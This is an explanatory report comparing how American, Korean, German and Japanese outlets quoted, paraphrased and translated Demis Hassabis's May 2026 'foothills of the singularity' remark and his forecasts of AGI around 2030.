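# How global media reported Demis Hassabis's May 2026 remarks on the singularity and AGI

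## What Hassabis said in May 2026 and what the terms mean

Demis Hassabis is a British artificial intelligence researcher who founded the laboratory DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with a second research group, Google Brain, in 2023, as Harry McCracken recounts in Fast Company Middle East's *Demis Hassabis isn’t shying away from AI’s biggest questions* (2026). The combined lab, Google DeepMind, builds Gemini, the family of AI models used across Google's products. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In May 2026 he was chief executive of Google DeepMind; Google's *Featured authors* page now lists him as Chair of Google DeepMind and Chief Scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

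Google I/O, Google's yearly conference for software developers in Mountain View, California, opens with a keynote at which executives show new products. Hassabis closed the 2026 keynote, on Tuesday 19 May, by saying that people would look back and realise they "were standing in the foothills of the singularity". In interviews that week he also said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) around 2030. Outlets in many countries reported the remarks but disagreed about what he had predicted and for when. Some of the disagreement arose because "singularity" and "AGI" have several meanings in general use, and Hassabis uses them in his own way.

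### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work a human mind can, though writers set the threshold in different places. McCracken describes AGI as AI at least level with human thinking "across an array of domains". Hassabis has a stricter definition. In an earlier interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, which heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reported, he said that AGI must show all the cognitive abilities humans have, and added, "And I mean all." He also warned against using AGI as a marketing term. The choice of definition affects any forecast, because a system that is superb at coding and mathematics but cannot learn a new job as it goes along might meet McCracken's definition but would not meet Hassabis's.

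Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. A machine that matched a competent person at everything would be AGI even if it surpassed nobody, so AGI does not have to be superintelligent.

Recursive self-improvement is the process that might lead from AGI to the singularity. AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones, with little human help. The British statistician I. J. Good described this process in 1965. He wrote that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could also design better machines than people can, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion".

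The singularity usually means the point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence, improves itself and makes the future unpredictable. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, popularised the term in a 1993 essay, arguing that nobody could foresee what life would be like after greater-than-human intelligence arrived. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the term to a wide readership with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which he expected human-level machines by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. Journalists covering I/O mostly used a shorter version of the usual definition. MIT Technology Review's *Google I/O showed how the path for AI-driven science is shifting* (2026), for example, calls the singularity a theoretical future moment when AI rapidly exceeds human intelligence and transforms the world.

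Hassabis came across the word "singularity" long before 2026. In August 2010, aged 34, he gave a talk beside San Francisco Bay on ways to build AGI. According to an account on the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) website, he stalled on stage before he could bring himself to say the term. In its history of the company, *DeepMind and Google* identifies the conference as the Singularity Summit and explains that futurists used "the Singularity" to mean the most likely consequence of AGI. In 2026 Hassabis separated the two ideas less than the futurists had, and in January he did not separate them at all.

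### January: "nowhere near that"

On 20 January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg interviewed Hassabis at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland. The Verge, an American technology site, later quoted him calling the singularity "another word for a full AGI arriving" and saying that the field was "nowhere near that". A written summary of the interview, Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), presents the point as a disagreement with Elon Musk, whose talk of the singularity Hassabis considered "very premature".

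In the same interview he put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50 percent. This is consistent with "nowhere near" if that phrase describes what AI systems could then do and the 50 percent reflects how fast he thought they might improve. His list of what was missing supports this reading. He told Chang that current systems could not come up with new scientific hypotheses, and finding the right question is often harder than finding the answer. They also stopped learning once their training ended, and they were excellent at some things but poor at others, which he calls "jagged intelligence". An agent that can do 95 percent of a job is of little use to someone who wants to hand over the whole job.

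He guessed that the field still needed fewer than five breakthroughs. He gave even odds on whether transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, would be enough by themselves. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos that week that Hassabis had also described existing systems as "nowhere near" human-level AGI. If the singularity is just the arrival of AGI, as it was for him, then saying that AGI is not close also means saying that the singularity is not close.

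### The keynote of 19 May

Hassabis appeared on stage twice during the keynote. The first time, about fifteen minutes in, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called him up to introduce Gemini Omni, a model that generates video from text, images and other video. According to the transcript in *Sundar Pichai Opening Remarks* (2026), Hassabis told the audience that AI capabilities had leapt forward over the past year, that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves) could now plan and act on people's behalf, and that AGI "is just a few years away". He then presented Omni as progress towards AGI, since a general intelligence would have to understand and simulate the physical world.

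Hassabis returned at the very end of the keynote to talk about Gemini for Science, a set of tools for researchers, and WeatherNext, a forecasting model. He said that people would one day look back and see that "we were standing in the foothills of the singularity", and he introduced the prediction with "I think we will realize". *Google I/O 2026* (2026) and The Verge both give this wording. The live blog in Engadget's *Google I/O 2026* (2026) has nearly the same words, in the entry directly before the one announcing that the keynote is over.

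Slightly different versions of the quote circulated at once. *Google talks ‘singularity’ while scaling up agentic AI for enterprises* (2026) has "I think we all realise", most likely a mishearing of "we'll realise", which sounds almost the same when spoken. The error changes the meaning by implying that everyone in the room already has an insight that Hassabis placed in the future.

Hassabis imagined people looking back on 2026 from some later date, and used the past tense "we were standing" to place the foothills in their past. Foothills come before a mountain, so he was describing the singularity as still ahead, not announcing its arrival, and he did not say how far away it was or how long it would take to reach. He also hedged with "I think". He mentioned AGI in the closing passage without giving a year. The closest he came to a date in the keynote was "just a few years away", which he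 had said about two hours earlier while introducing a video model. A report that puts the two remarks side by side can give readers the impression that he predicted a date for the singularity, which he did not do on that stage.

A month later, at Stanford University, Hassabis repeated the sentence but added "Ten years from now" at the start (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). The keynote version did not include that phrase.

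### The evening of 19 May: "the era that we're in"

A few hours after the event, Hassabis spoke to Reed Albergotti, technology editor of the news site Semafor. *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'* (Albergotti, 2026) is the best evidence for what he meant, because Albergotti asked him about the line so soon afterwards and quoted his answer. Hassabis told him that, as he personally understood the term, the singularity "means the era that we're in."

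The same article misquotes the line it is about. Albergotti quotes Hassabis as saying on stage, "We're at the foothills of the singularity," which leaves out the imagined look back from the future and turns the line into a flat statement about the present.

Hassabis used the word "singularity" differently in his answer to Albergotti than in the Bloomberg interview. In January he meant the arrival of full AGI, which he said was not close. By May he meant a period that people were already living in. His AGI forecast did not shift to match, since he gave even odds by 2030 in January and a date of about 2030 in May, and he had not relaxed his idea of what would count as AGI. Most of the change over those four months was in how he used the word, so comparing only his remarks on the singularity would exaggerate how far he had changed his mind about the timing.

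In January Hassabis had complained that AI could not take over whole tasks, but by May he was describing agents that had begun to do so. "This year, I really felt … that it's the beginning," he told Albergotti, pointing to agents that had started to be useful, coding that was "starting to work properly" and faster progress in areas of science and mathematics. He may have had in mind a demonstration Google had just given, in which its Antigravity software had 93 AI agents work for 12 hours to write the core of an operating system. The presenter said the computing charges came to less than $1,000.

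### 20 May: two more conversations

The next day Hassabis spoke publicly at the conference with Mike Allen, a co-founder of the news company Axios. Google's page for the session, *A new era of discovery*, advertises a talk about how AI is helping with some of the hardest scientific problems, but press reports focused on his remarks about this year's agentic systems. According to *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis Predicts AI Singularity at Google I/O* (2026), Hassabis said that with these systems "we can start feeling it now", and the article takes "it" to mean the singularity. As an example, he said he had been using AI late at night to build small video games that would once have taken him many months.

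TelecomLive's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis’ remarks on AI at I/O* (2026) likewise dates these words to the day after the keynote. The site OfficeChai used a longer version of the same quotation, which comes from the session with Allen, not the keynote.

digifella's *Demis Hassabis on AGI’s Imminent Arrival and AI’s Scientific Transformation* (2026), which Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash model generated from the video, gives a fuller outline of the session. According to the outline, Hassabis expects AGI around 2030 and proposes what he calls the "Einstein Test", in which an AI is given only what physicists knew in 1901 to see whether it can arrive at special relativity, as Einstein did in 1905. He thinks today's systems would fail and future ones should pass. The test addresses the same gap in scientific creativity that he had described to Chang in January, and it is the clearest sign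 that his standard for AGI had not changed.

The summary is less reliable on the singularity. According to the summary, AGI will bring on an era that Hassabis calls "the foothills of the singularity", which puts the foothills after AGI. On stage, he had put them in the present, before AGI. He may have phrased it loosely to Allen, but it seems more likely that the model garbled what he said.

Hassabis also spoke to the interviewer Roberto Nickson on 20 May, in a video published on 11 June. Nickson mentions the applause he had noticed "yesterday", which dates the conversation to the day after the keynote. According to the transcript site's summary, *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything (Google DeepMind CEO Interview)* (2026), Hassabis expects AGI around 2030, plus or minus a year, with more confidence than before, and defines the singularity as the era after AGI arrives.

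This is hard to reconcile with what he had told Albergotti the evening before. If the era starts with AGI, it has not begun, because Hassabis said in the same conversation that AGI was about four years away. Semafor quoted him directly and the other source paraphrased him, so Semafor's version should count for more on the wording. But the paraphrase fits the foothills image better, since foothills come before a mountain and people in 2026 would still be approaching a singularity that begins with AGI. If the singularity is the present era, the foothills have to be its early stage, which his comment about "the beginning" can support.

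Hassabis probably had no sharp boundary in mind. Across these interviews he uses "singularity" for the arrival of AGI and the years around it, and where he sets its start seems to depend on what the interviewer has just asked. None of his definitions on record from January or May requires that machines first become far smarter than people or begin to redesign themselves. Those conditions are central to the idea in Good, Vinge and Kurzweil, and many readers would have assumed they applied here.

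### The dates he gave to Fast Company and Axios

McCracken, technology editor of the business magazine Fast Company, also interviewed Hassabis during the week of the conference and got his plainest forecast for AGI: "2030 is when I expect it to arrive, either plus or minus a year." That means between 2029 and 2031. The line under the article's headline shortens this to "by 2030", which leaves out the possibility that AGI arrives later.

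Hassabis also used the word "foothills" when speaking to Fast Company Middle East, but not about the singularity. "There's a lot that we're sort of in the foothills of now," he said, referring to very capable models that can act for themselves and the dangers they bring. He expected that AI could speed up chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats within a year or a year and a half. Since he used the metaphor that week for early stages in general, it would be a mistake to read too precise a theory into the keynote sentence.

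Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, a longer piece published on 26 May, reports that Hassabis still broadly expects AGI around 2030 and now sees 2029 as a possibility. The same day's newsletter edition, Axios (2026), calls 2030 his "central estimate", which is the outlet's phrase and not a quotation. Both texts say that Hassabis spoke to Axios after his appearance at I/O, and neither mentions Allen, so the quotations may come from a separate interview and should not be treated as part of the public session of 20 May. Hassabis gave the nearer date because he was increasingly confident that the industry had found the right technical path. He described the next year of AI agents as "a little bit like a practice run" for the far more powerful systems to follow.

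The article is also the only one from that week in which Hassabis discussed recursive self-improvement at any length. He said all the leading labs were "quite focused on that" and that it would bring faster research along with risks. At present he saw "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers much more productive and the engineers then build better AI. People remain in the loop, and Axios noted that systems were not yet improving on their own. So by Hassabis's own account, the process that drives the singularity on the usual definition had not properly begun, although he had just told his audience they were in its foothills.

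### Why he chose the word

Hassabis had considered the closing line in advance. "We debated it back and forth," he told Albergotti, without saying with whom. He said he was closing the show and "wanted to be authentic about what I'm thinking with AGI". By this account, he was being candid at the end of more than two hours of product announcements. He also linked the singularity to AGI again, by answering a question about the singularity with his thinking on AGI.

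A week later he gave a more tactical reason. Axios reported that he had chosen his words to create urgency among governments, economists and the wider public. "This is partly why I use some of the terms I used," he said, admitting they "were a little bit provocative". He worried that discussion of AI's effects on society was still largely confined to technology circles, and said his economist friends in particular were "still not taking this seriously enough". He thought safety work needed to speed up and approved of a possible US executive order that would require testing new models before release. He called Mythos, a model from the rival lab Anthropic, "a good warning shot across the bow" after its abilities caught businesses and governments unprepared.

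Hassabis may have believed what he said and also said it for effect, since "partly" allows for both motives. But the admission makes the word "singularity" less informative about his forecast. He chose it with an audience in mind, after an argument about whether to use it at all, and four months earlier he had called talk of the singularity premature. He repeated his estimate of 2030, give or take a year, to one interviewer after another in nearly the same form. That estimate is a better guide than the "foothills" remark to what he expected in May 2026 and when he expected it.

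## How the first American reports presented the remarks

Not every American report on the evening of the keynote included the closing line. *Google's I/O conference showed how the company is being completely rebuilt* (Oreskovic and Goldman, 2026), published by Fortune at 6:10 p.m. Eastern time on 19 May, gave a full account of the event. It covered the redesigned search box, the new audio glasses and Google's plan to spend between $180 billion and $190 billion in 2026, but mentioned neither Hassabis nor the singularity.

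The Verge, Semafor, Business Insider, CIO, MIT Technology Review and Axios reported the remark between 19 and 26 May. The Verge, CIO and MIT Technology Review started from the speech, while Semafor and Axios had their own interviews. Business Insider drew on the speech and on Hassabis's onstage conversation the next day with Mike Allen of Axios.

### The reports in order of publication

*Demis Hassabis said this might be the ‘foothills of the singularity.’ What?* (Bonifield, 2026), published by The Verge on 19 May, quotes six consecutive sentences from the closing passage of the speech, including the promise of a "new golden age of scientific discovery and progress". The article omits what Hassabis said on stage about safety but refers to his January interview with Bloomberg. Its full text appears on a site that copies The Verge's articles. A summary by the aggregator AInauten News links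 to the original under the same headline, so the words "might be" seem to be The Verge's own.

Semafor last updated Albergotti's interview with Hassabis on 20 May. The interview's headline is *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, and much of the conversation was about how those products might lead to AGI. Hassabis said that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, was testing AI models that would give vehicles a kind of "imagination" for dangerous situations. He said he could also imagine an AI that plans in images instead of text. Albergotti did not include a predicted year for AGI, although Hassabis gave one to several other interviewers that week.

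CIO (2026), a trade publication for the executives who run companies' computer systems, published *Google talks ‘singularity’ while scaling up agentic AI for enterprises* at 12:56 UTC on 20 May. The article drew on the speech and comments from two market analysts, and quoted more of Hassabis's remarks on risk than Bonifield or Albergotti did. Hassabis had told the audience that AGI could help humanity flourish "if built right" and that Google needed to be "clear-eyed about the potential challenges". The article gave no date for AGI, only a remark that people still dispute the timelines.

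Business Insider's coverage is harder to identify, because the texts of the two articles it probably published come from a website that reposts news. *Google I/O 2026*, a list of five takeaways from the first day, mentions developers "interviewed by Business Insider", so its origin is fairly clear. *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis Predicts AI Singularity at Google I/O* names no outlet. It probably has the same source, since both texts describe gasps in the audience and explain the singularity in similar terms, but the reposting site could have written the headline. Most of the second article comes from the conversation with Allen on 20 May. It quotes Hassabis calling himself "a cautious optimist", and the writer adds that Hassabis does not expect machines to take over the world.

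The two articles differ on which remark made people gasp. In the list of takeaways, "some in the audience" gasp at a "sweeping statement", right after the sentence about a golden age of discovery. A start-up founder told the writer he had photographed Hassabis at that moment for posterity. In the other article, the gasps directly follow the foothills sentence. Only this version presents the singularity as what shocked the audience, though either account could be right.

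MIT Technology Review published *Google I/O showed how the path for AI-driven science is shifting* on Friday 22 May. The writer, who had been in the audience, opened with the foothills remark, though neither Hassabis nor the singularity is in the headline.

Axios came last, on 26 May, with two versions of one interview. The website's headline was *DeepMind CEO: AI agents are a "practice run" for AGI*, while the newsletter, Axios' *AI+* (2026), used *Demis Hassabis pushes AGI urgency*. According to the website's opening sentence, Hassabis said at the conference both that humanity is standing in the foothills and that society has "only a few years left to prepare for AGI". The newsletter ties only the first statement to the conference. This version is safer, because on stage he had said that AGI was a few years away, and the urging to prepare fits better with what he told Axios afterwards.

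### Changes to the quotation

In the keynote, Hassabis predicted that people "will realize" that "we were standing in the foothills of the singularity". Most journalists quoted at least part of this correctly. The changes came mainly in paraphrases.

| Report | Inside quotation marks | In the writer's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Bonifield, The Verge | Whole sentence, correct | "we've possibly arrived at" the foothills |
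| Semafor | "We're at the foothills of the singularity" | Said "on stage" |
| CIO | Whole sentence, with "we all realise" | The industry "now sits at" the foothills |
| *Google I/O 2026* | Whole sentence, correct | Humanity is "getting closer and closer" to the singularity |
| *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis Predicts AI Singularity at Google I/O* | Whole sentence, correct | The singularity is "near" |
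| MIT Technology Review | "standing in the foothills of the singularity" | "we are currently" |
| Axios | "foothills of the singularity" | "humanity is standing in" them |

Only Semafor used the present tense in a direct quotation. The last five of the seven words it quoted match what Hassabis said. Semafor's Albergotti reported that Hassabis said the words on stage, so the quotation did not come from the interview. Albergotti may have written it down from memory.

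MIT Technology Review changed the tense less noticeably. It quoted seven of Hassabis's words accurately but introduced them with "proclaimed that we are currently", which put them in the present tense. CIO and Axios also used the present tense, with "now sits" and "is standing". Both replaced Hassabis's "we", which could mean the people in the hall, the AI field or everyone alive. CIO applied the remark to the industry and Axios applied it to humanity.

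The change of tense affects how sure Hassabis sounded more than where he placed 2026. People can only realise what is true, so if he thinks they will one day realise that they were in the foothills in 2026, a journalist can fairly report that he thinks they are there now. He nearly confirmed this that evening, when he told Albergotti that the singularity meant the present era. But the present-tense version omits his "I think" and the suggestion that people would see only in hindsight where they had been, which makes "We're at the foothills" sound like something a listener could check.

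Reports lose more of the remark when they also omit "foothills". The Verge's executive editor introduced a podcast about the event on the day of the keynote, and a republished copy of that introduction, *We react to Google I/O 2026* (Kastrenakes, 2026), mentions "DeepMind’s leader saying the singularity is near". The article on the conversation with Allen also uses "near", but the word does not appear in Hassabis's quoted remarks in either text. The two writers may have used it because it is in the title of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*.

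Hassabis's next sentence is the best evidence that he thought the singularity was still to come: "It will be a profound moment for humanity." CIO and Bonifield both quoted it. But Bonifield's article opens with "Welcome to a 'profound moment for humanity'", a joke at Google's expense, and then quotes the passage in which Hassabis puts the moment in the future. A reader who stopped at the opening would think he had said it had already arrived.

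Numbers also changed between reports. According to the article on the conversation with Allen, Hassabis said that AI would be "100 times as impactful as the Industrial Revolution". *Notes From the Foothills of the Singularity* (2026), an article in the American newsletter Every, gives the forecast as ten times the impact at ten times the speed. The larger figure probably came from multiplying the two. The machine-written outline by digifella still mentions both impact and speed, with "100 times more impactful and faster". A change ten times as large and ten times as fast is a different forecast from one that is 100 times as large, and the first article does not indicate that its figure included speed.

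The present-tense version of the foothills line was still in use in August, when Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) described Hassabis as having "declared we're" standing in the foothills. The article also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Even the firmer, present-tense version of Hassabis's remark is more cautious than Altman's.

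### "Might be", "predicts" and "claims"

Bonifield's headline understates Hassabis's confidence, whereas Semafor's quotation overstates it. "Might be" is weaker than "I think we will realize", since a person can say that something might be so without believing it. The headline also ends with "What?", which adds a reaction to the report. It still conveys that Hassabis expressed some uncertainty, which "claims" and "predicts" do not.

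The title of the reposted article on Allen's conversation uses "predicts", as does the web address of Semafor's article, though Semafor's headline has the neutral "on". News sites often keep an article's web address after an editor rewrites the headline, so "predicts" may have been in Semafor's original headline. The verb is partly accurate, because Hassabis predicted in the keynote how people would later see the present and gave a forecast for AGI in the interviews. But the headline *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis Predicts AI Singularity at Google I/O* suggests that he forecast the singularity itself, for which he had given no date.

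None of the six outlets used "claims" in their headlines, but sites that summarised their work did. The aggregator Feedbagel listed Bonifield's article as *Demis Hassabis claims we're at the 'foothills of the singularity'*, which dropped the "might be" but still credited Bonifield. The AI Report's *Google DeepMind CEO Claims We're at 'Foothills of the Singularity'* is a short report based on MIT Technology Review's article, whose headline doesn't mention a claim. In both titles, "claims" suggests that readers should doubt Hassabis, while "we're at" makes his statement sound firmer than it was.

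Secondhand reports also sometimes changed an article's argument. The AInauten News summary said unnamed critics were asking whether the language reflects progress or is hype around tools that "still struggle with basic reliability". Bonifield quoted no critics and did not discuss reliability. The AI Report kept MIT Technology Review's point that the singularity is theoretical but left out the article's subject, a comparison between Google and OpenAI.

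CIO's headline has Google as its subject and puts "singularity" in quotation marks, which distances the publication somewhat from the word. But the subheading in its takeaways list reads "The singularity is coming", with no quotation marks or speaker, although the paragraphs below it properly attribute the idea to Hassabis.

### Sceptical and sympathetic readings

Bonifield treated the remark as an example of how technology executives talk. According to the line under the headline, the presentation "turned philosophical" after "a couple of hours of apps and itineraries". Bonifield compared Hassabis with Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who has called AI "cognitive amplifier tools", and with Amit Jain of the video company Luma AI, who said last year that AI was the key to saving Hollywood. The comparison presents talk of the singularity as a familiar kind of sales talk. It does not show that Hassabis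 was wrong, and Bonifield does not test Hassabis's claims about AI's abilities.

Kastrenakes was puzzled that a claim as bold as the near arrival of AGI and the singularity had received only "one sentence" on stage. He was right about the singularity but not about AGI. Hassabis had brought up AGI early in the keynote, and in the closing passage he called it "the most profound and impactful technology ever invented", as CIO reported. The objection still has some force, because it is odd to spend two hours on topics like shopping carts and smart glasses if the company's research chief believes a historic change is near.

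In Semafor, Albergotti called the ending "poetic, if slightly abrupt", but he took it as a reminder of what the products were leading to. He saw every small new feature as a sign of the "steady march of AI capability". His best example was Gemini Omni. Google had presented it on stage as a toy for turning home videos into surreal ones, but Hassabis told him that video models could be the key to general-purpose robots and AGI. Albergotti thus treated the apps and itineraries as evidence for the closing line, but almost any product could be used this way, and he did not say what a disappointing year would have looked like.

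Business Insider's list of takeaways, *Google I/O 2026*, reported that the audience groaned when Sundar Pichai said Gemini 3.5 Pro, the larger model many had expected, would not be ready until the following month. Three developers told the writer that Gemini was behind Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex at writing software. Both points count against Google's position in the race, but much less against Hassabis's remark, because he was talking about the whole period and a rival's better coding agent also supports his view. The writer treated Google's position and Hassabis's larger claim separately and was fairly sympathetic on the latter, presenting him as an optimist among people in Silicon Valley who fear that AI could wipe out humanity.

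Every was even more sympathetic. The title of its 22 May article presents the foothills, without quotation marks, as the place the article was written from. The writer admitted that the event had "less wow but more dutiful iteration" than the previous year's, but thought it might still be Google's most important I/O. Like Albergotti, the writer thought the modest improvements added up to something significant, whereas The Verge's writers had considered much the same improvements a poor match for such a grand ending.

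CIO's article interpreted the language as a sign of what Google wanted to sell. Yugal Joshi, of the research firm Everest Group, advised technology chiefs to read the announcements, in the article's paraphrase, "less as a literal AGI prediction" and more as a push for companies to run whole operations on Google's agents. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research said that a vendor presenting its technology as a path to AGI offers customers something that should not go out of date, but that they may then find it hard to leave. Neither analyst said whether AGI was close, and their advice would apply either way. This interpretation is useful to buyers, but it cannot explain why Hassabis chose "singularity" when he could have sold the same software by saying "AGI".

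MIT Technology Review's writer, who was in the hall, was struck that Hassabis made the remark while presenting Google's tools for scientists. The article's introductory line contrasts those tools with OpenAI's general-purpose reasoning models, which were winning attention for new results in mathematics. The week's most prominent result, mentioned in Axios's newsletter, was probably an unreleased OpenAI model's solution to the planar unit distance problem. Paul Erdős posed the problem in 1946, asking how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The setting was awkward for Google because Hassabis was introducing specialised software, while some of the strongest evidence that week for rapid progress came from a competitor's general model.

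Axios treated the remark as a warning. It called the next wave of agents a "societal stress test" for the more powerful systems to follow, and ended by asking whether people would use the years before AGI to prepare or spend them on more "hype and backlash". This framing had the most direct support from Hassabis, who told Axios that he had picked provocative terms to create urgency. Axios was also generous to him, in that it quoted nobody who doubted the forecast and did not point out that he ran one of the laboratories whose work made the preparation he called for necessary.

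### The missing January interview

Only Bonifield told readers that Hassabis had sounded different four months earlier. Bonifield's article ends with the January Bloomberg interview, including both "nowhere near" and the even odds of AGI by 2030. Semafor, CIO, Axios and both articles linked to Business Insider left the interview out. Semafor's omission is the most surprising, since Albergotti asked Hassabis what he meant by the word and printed an answer that did not match the one he gave in January.

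The Bloomberg quotations make the keynote look like a sharp reversal, but Bonifield could not have known how much of one it was, because Hassabis gave his new dates for AGI in interviews that came out after The Verge's article. Axios had the new dates but not the old odds. Its newsletter listed both the tone and "the shrinking timeline" as changes among AI leaders, while the website version mentioned only the urgency. Next to the January figure, "shrinking" would have looked like a strong word for Hassabis's own forecast, which had moved by a year at most.

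## How outlets outside the United States reported and translated the remarks

Digital Today (2026), a South Korean technology news site, included the January interview in its report, which it based on Bonifield's article for The Verge, the only American report to mention the interview. The Korean report did not keep Hassabis's "foothills" metaphor.

The foreign reports discussed here are examples, not a full survey of world coverage. They come from a small number of web searches, including one in Japanese and one in Korean, and the search index returned mostly English pages. Two web searches and one news search in Spanish found no report from May, and none of the examples is Russian. The searches did not cover Greek, Hindi, French, German or Chinese, although they did return one German newsletter. They therefore do not show whether Greek and Cypriot media treated Hassabis, whose father is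 Greek Cypriot, as a local success story.

### Korea: from "foothills" to "start"

Digital Today credits The Verge and dates the speech to 19 May. The quotations from Hassabis in its English edition are close to the originals in meaning but differ in wording, so they were probably translated into Korean and then back into English.

| Hassabis's words | Digital Today's English edition |
|---|---|
| "we were standing in the foothills of the singularity" | "we were standing at the start of the singularity" |
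| "I think we will realize" | "now may seem like" |
| "It will be a profound moment for humanity" | "a significant moment for humanity" |
| "another word for a full AGI arriving" (January) | "another way of expressing reaching full AGI" |
| "nowhere near that" (January) | "We are still a long way from it" |

The Korean writer may have replaced the mountain image with a general word for a beginning, or the Korean text may have kept the image and the English edition dropped it.

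Changing "foothills" to "start" makes the claim bolder, because it implies that people are already in the singularity rather than approaching it. But changing "realize" to "seem" makes the claim less confident, and Digital Today weakened it further by adding "may".

"Start" also contradicts the rest of the article. Digital Today explains that Hassabis uses "singularity" to mean the arrival of full AGI, and reports that he considers this a long way off. If so, the singularity could not have started by May 2026. "Foothills" would have avoided the contradiction. However, the mistranslation is closer to how Hassabis described the singularity to Albergotti that evening, as "the era that we're in". Digital Today does not mention that interview.

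Digital Today also put the "profound moment" in the present. Hassabis had said "It will be", but Digital Today wrote that he "described it as" a significant moment, where "it" appears to refer to the present. The error may have begun with Bonifield, who jokingly opened by welcoming readers to the moment as if it had arrived.

It is harder to trace why Digital Today reported that Hassabis called AI an "amplifier" of human creativity and problem-solving. According to a German summary of Bonifield's article, Hassabis described AGI as a "force multiplier", which could easily become "amplifier" when translated into Korean and back into English. But Bonifield also quoted Satya Nadella of Microsoft on "cognitive amplifier tools", so the Korean writer may have attributed Nadella's word to Hassabis. Translation is the simpler explanation, and it fits the other quotations.

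Digital Today reported that Hassabis introduced Gemini for Science "just before the keynote", but he introduced it during the keynote, shortly before the closing line.

Digital Today's Korean report leaves out Bonifield's mockery. It has no equivalent of the "What?" in The Verge's headline, and it drops the comparisons with Nadella and with Amit Jain of Luma AI. Instead, it offers several interpretations without attributing them to anyone. It reports, for example, that "an interpretation has emerged" that Google is starting to present AI as a turning point for humanity and not just as a better service. This stock phrase in Korean news writing lets a reporter comment without appearing to. Readers cannot tell whether the view belongs to an analyst, a rival company or the reporter.

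Digital Today gave more attention than Bonifield to Google's work for scientists. It quoted Hassabis's hope to "reimagine drug discovery with the goal of someday solving all diseases", and suggested that Google wanted to extend competition in AI from search and consumer services to research. It ended by asking which results and products Google would use to support the singularity remark. That is a fairer test than Bonifield's comparison with other executives' slogans, because research results could count for or against Hassabis.

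The article's most cautious interpretation is weaker. Digital Today presented the remark as part of a long-term vision, not "an official declaration that AGI is imminent", and cited the January interview as support. But about two hours earlier, Hassabis had told the same audience that AGI was "just a few years away". Digital Today left that out and wrote that he had "until recently" called AGI far off. The January caveats were accurate when he gave them, but by May he was telling interviewers that he expected AGI in about four years. A Korean reader would therefore have thought he was more cautious than he was at the time.

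In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, in a match in Seoul that drew enormous attention in Korea. Digital Today does not mention the match, and the only local detail in its English edition is Hassabis's name in Korean script, 허사비스.

### Germany: a headline that kept the mountains

AInauten News, a German newsletter about AI, also worked from Bonifield's article, but its translation kept the image of foothills. The web address of its item still contains a German headline with the word *Vorgebirge* (literally "fore-mountains"), from which a German reader would understand that higher ground was still ahead.

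The item itself is in English, but it changes the tense of the remarks. It reports that Hassabis called "this moment" both the foothills of the singularity and a profound moment for humanity. The first half is a reasonable paraphrase, but the second repeats the error in Digital Today's report. Both writers worked from Bonifield's article in The Verge, and the joke at the top of that article most likely caused the error.

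In a short comment under the summary, the newsletter's writer thinks Hassabis has earned the right to make large claims about AGI because DeepMind keeps producing real research, but calls the foothills line "classic big-tech rhetoric". The writer worries that inflated expectations will lead to another "AI winter", when disappointed investors and governments stop funding the field, and advises people who build products to follow measurable jumps in ability and ignore keynote quotations.

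That is sensible advice for someone choosing software, but it is less convincing as an argument against Hassabis because it relies on today's tools failing at simple tasks. Hassabis made the same complaint in January, when he described AI's abilities as jagged, and he still gave even odds of AGI by 2030. A critic would need to show that such failures will last, and the comment gives no reason to think they will.

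### Japan: two sources, one interview

The Japanese news site Gigazine drew on two English texts, an Axios article published on 26 May and a Substack newsletter by Michael Parekh. The two are much less independent than they look, because the newsletter consists largely of quotations from Axios, with Parekh's comments in between.

Parekh copied the full opening sentence of the Axios article, which places the call to prepare for AGI at the conference, although the call probably came from the later interview. Comparing the two texts would show that they agree, but only because Parekh repeated Axios.

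Parekh preserved most of the useful detail. His excerpts include Hassabis's statement that he was discussing possible safety measures with the heads of other leading AI labs, Axios's note that Hassabis would not give specifics, and Hassabis's remark that this was "a good moment to kind of strike while the iron is hot" on safety. They also include Axios's caution that AI systems were not yet getting better on their own. A Japanese writer working only from the newsletter would have had nearly everything needed for an accurate report.

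The comments are less reliable. Parekh wrote that Hassabis had outlined "an earlier timeline than he's ever talked about before", and seems to place this at the end of the conference. Axios had reported only that Hassabis still broadly expected AGI around 2030 and now saw 2029 as a possibility, which he said in an interview, not in the closing speech. Even the 2029 date may not have been new. In January Hassabis had put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50 percent. Unless he thought all of that chance fell in the final year, he must already have considered 2029 possible, and by May he had come to take it more seriously.

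Parekh also treated AGI, superintelligence and the singularity as different names for much the same thing. Hassabis does tie the singularity closely to AGI, but he had not said that AGI must far exceed the best humans, as superintelligence would.

Parekh was more suspicious of the motive than Axios was. He found such language unexpected from Google and called the remarks a "well timed opportunistic effort by Google" to join a discussion that OpenAI and Anthropic had led. He thought Google wanted more influence with governments. The timing gives his view some support, because both rivals had recently released models that drew attention to the dangers of AI in cybersecurity. Hassabis admitted to choosing provocative words, but Axios reported that he did so to create urgency. Neither Parekh nor Axios offers evidence that he was trying to catch up with competitors.

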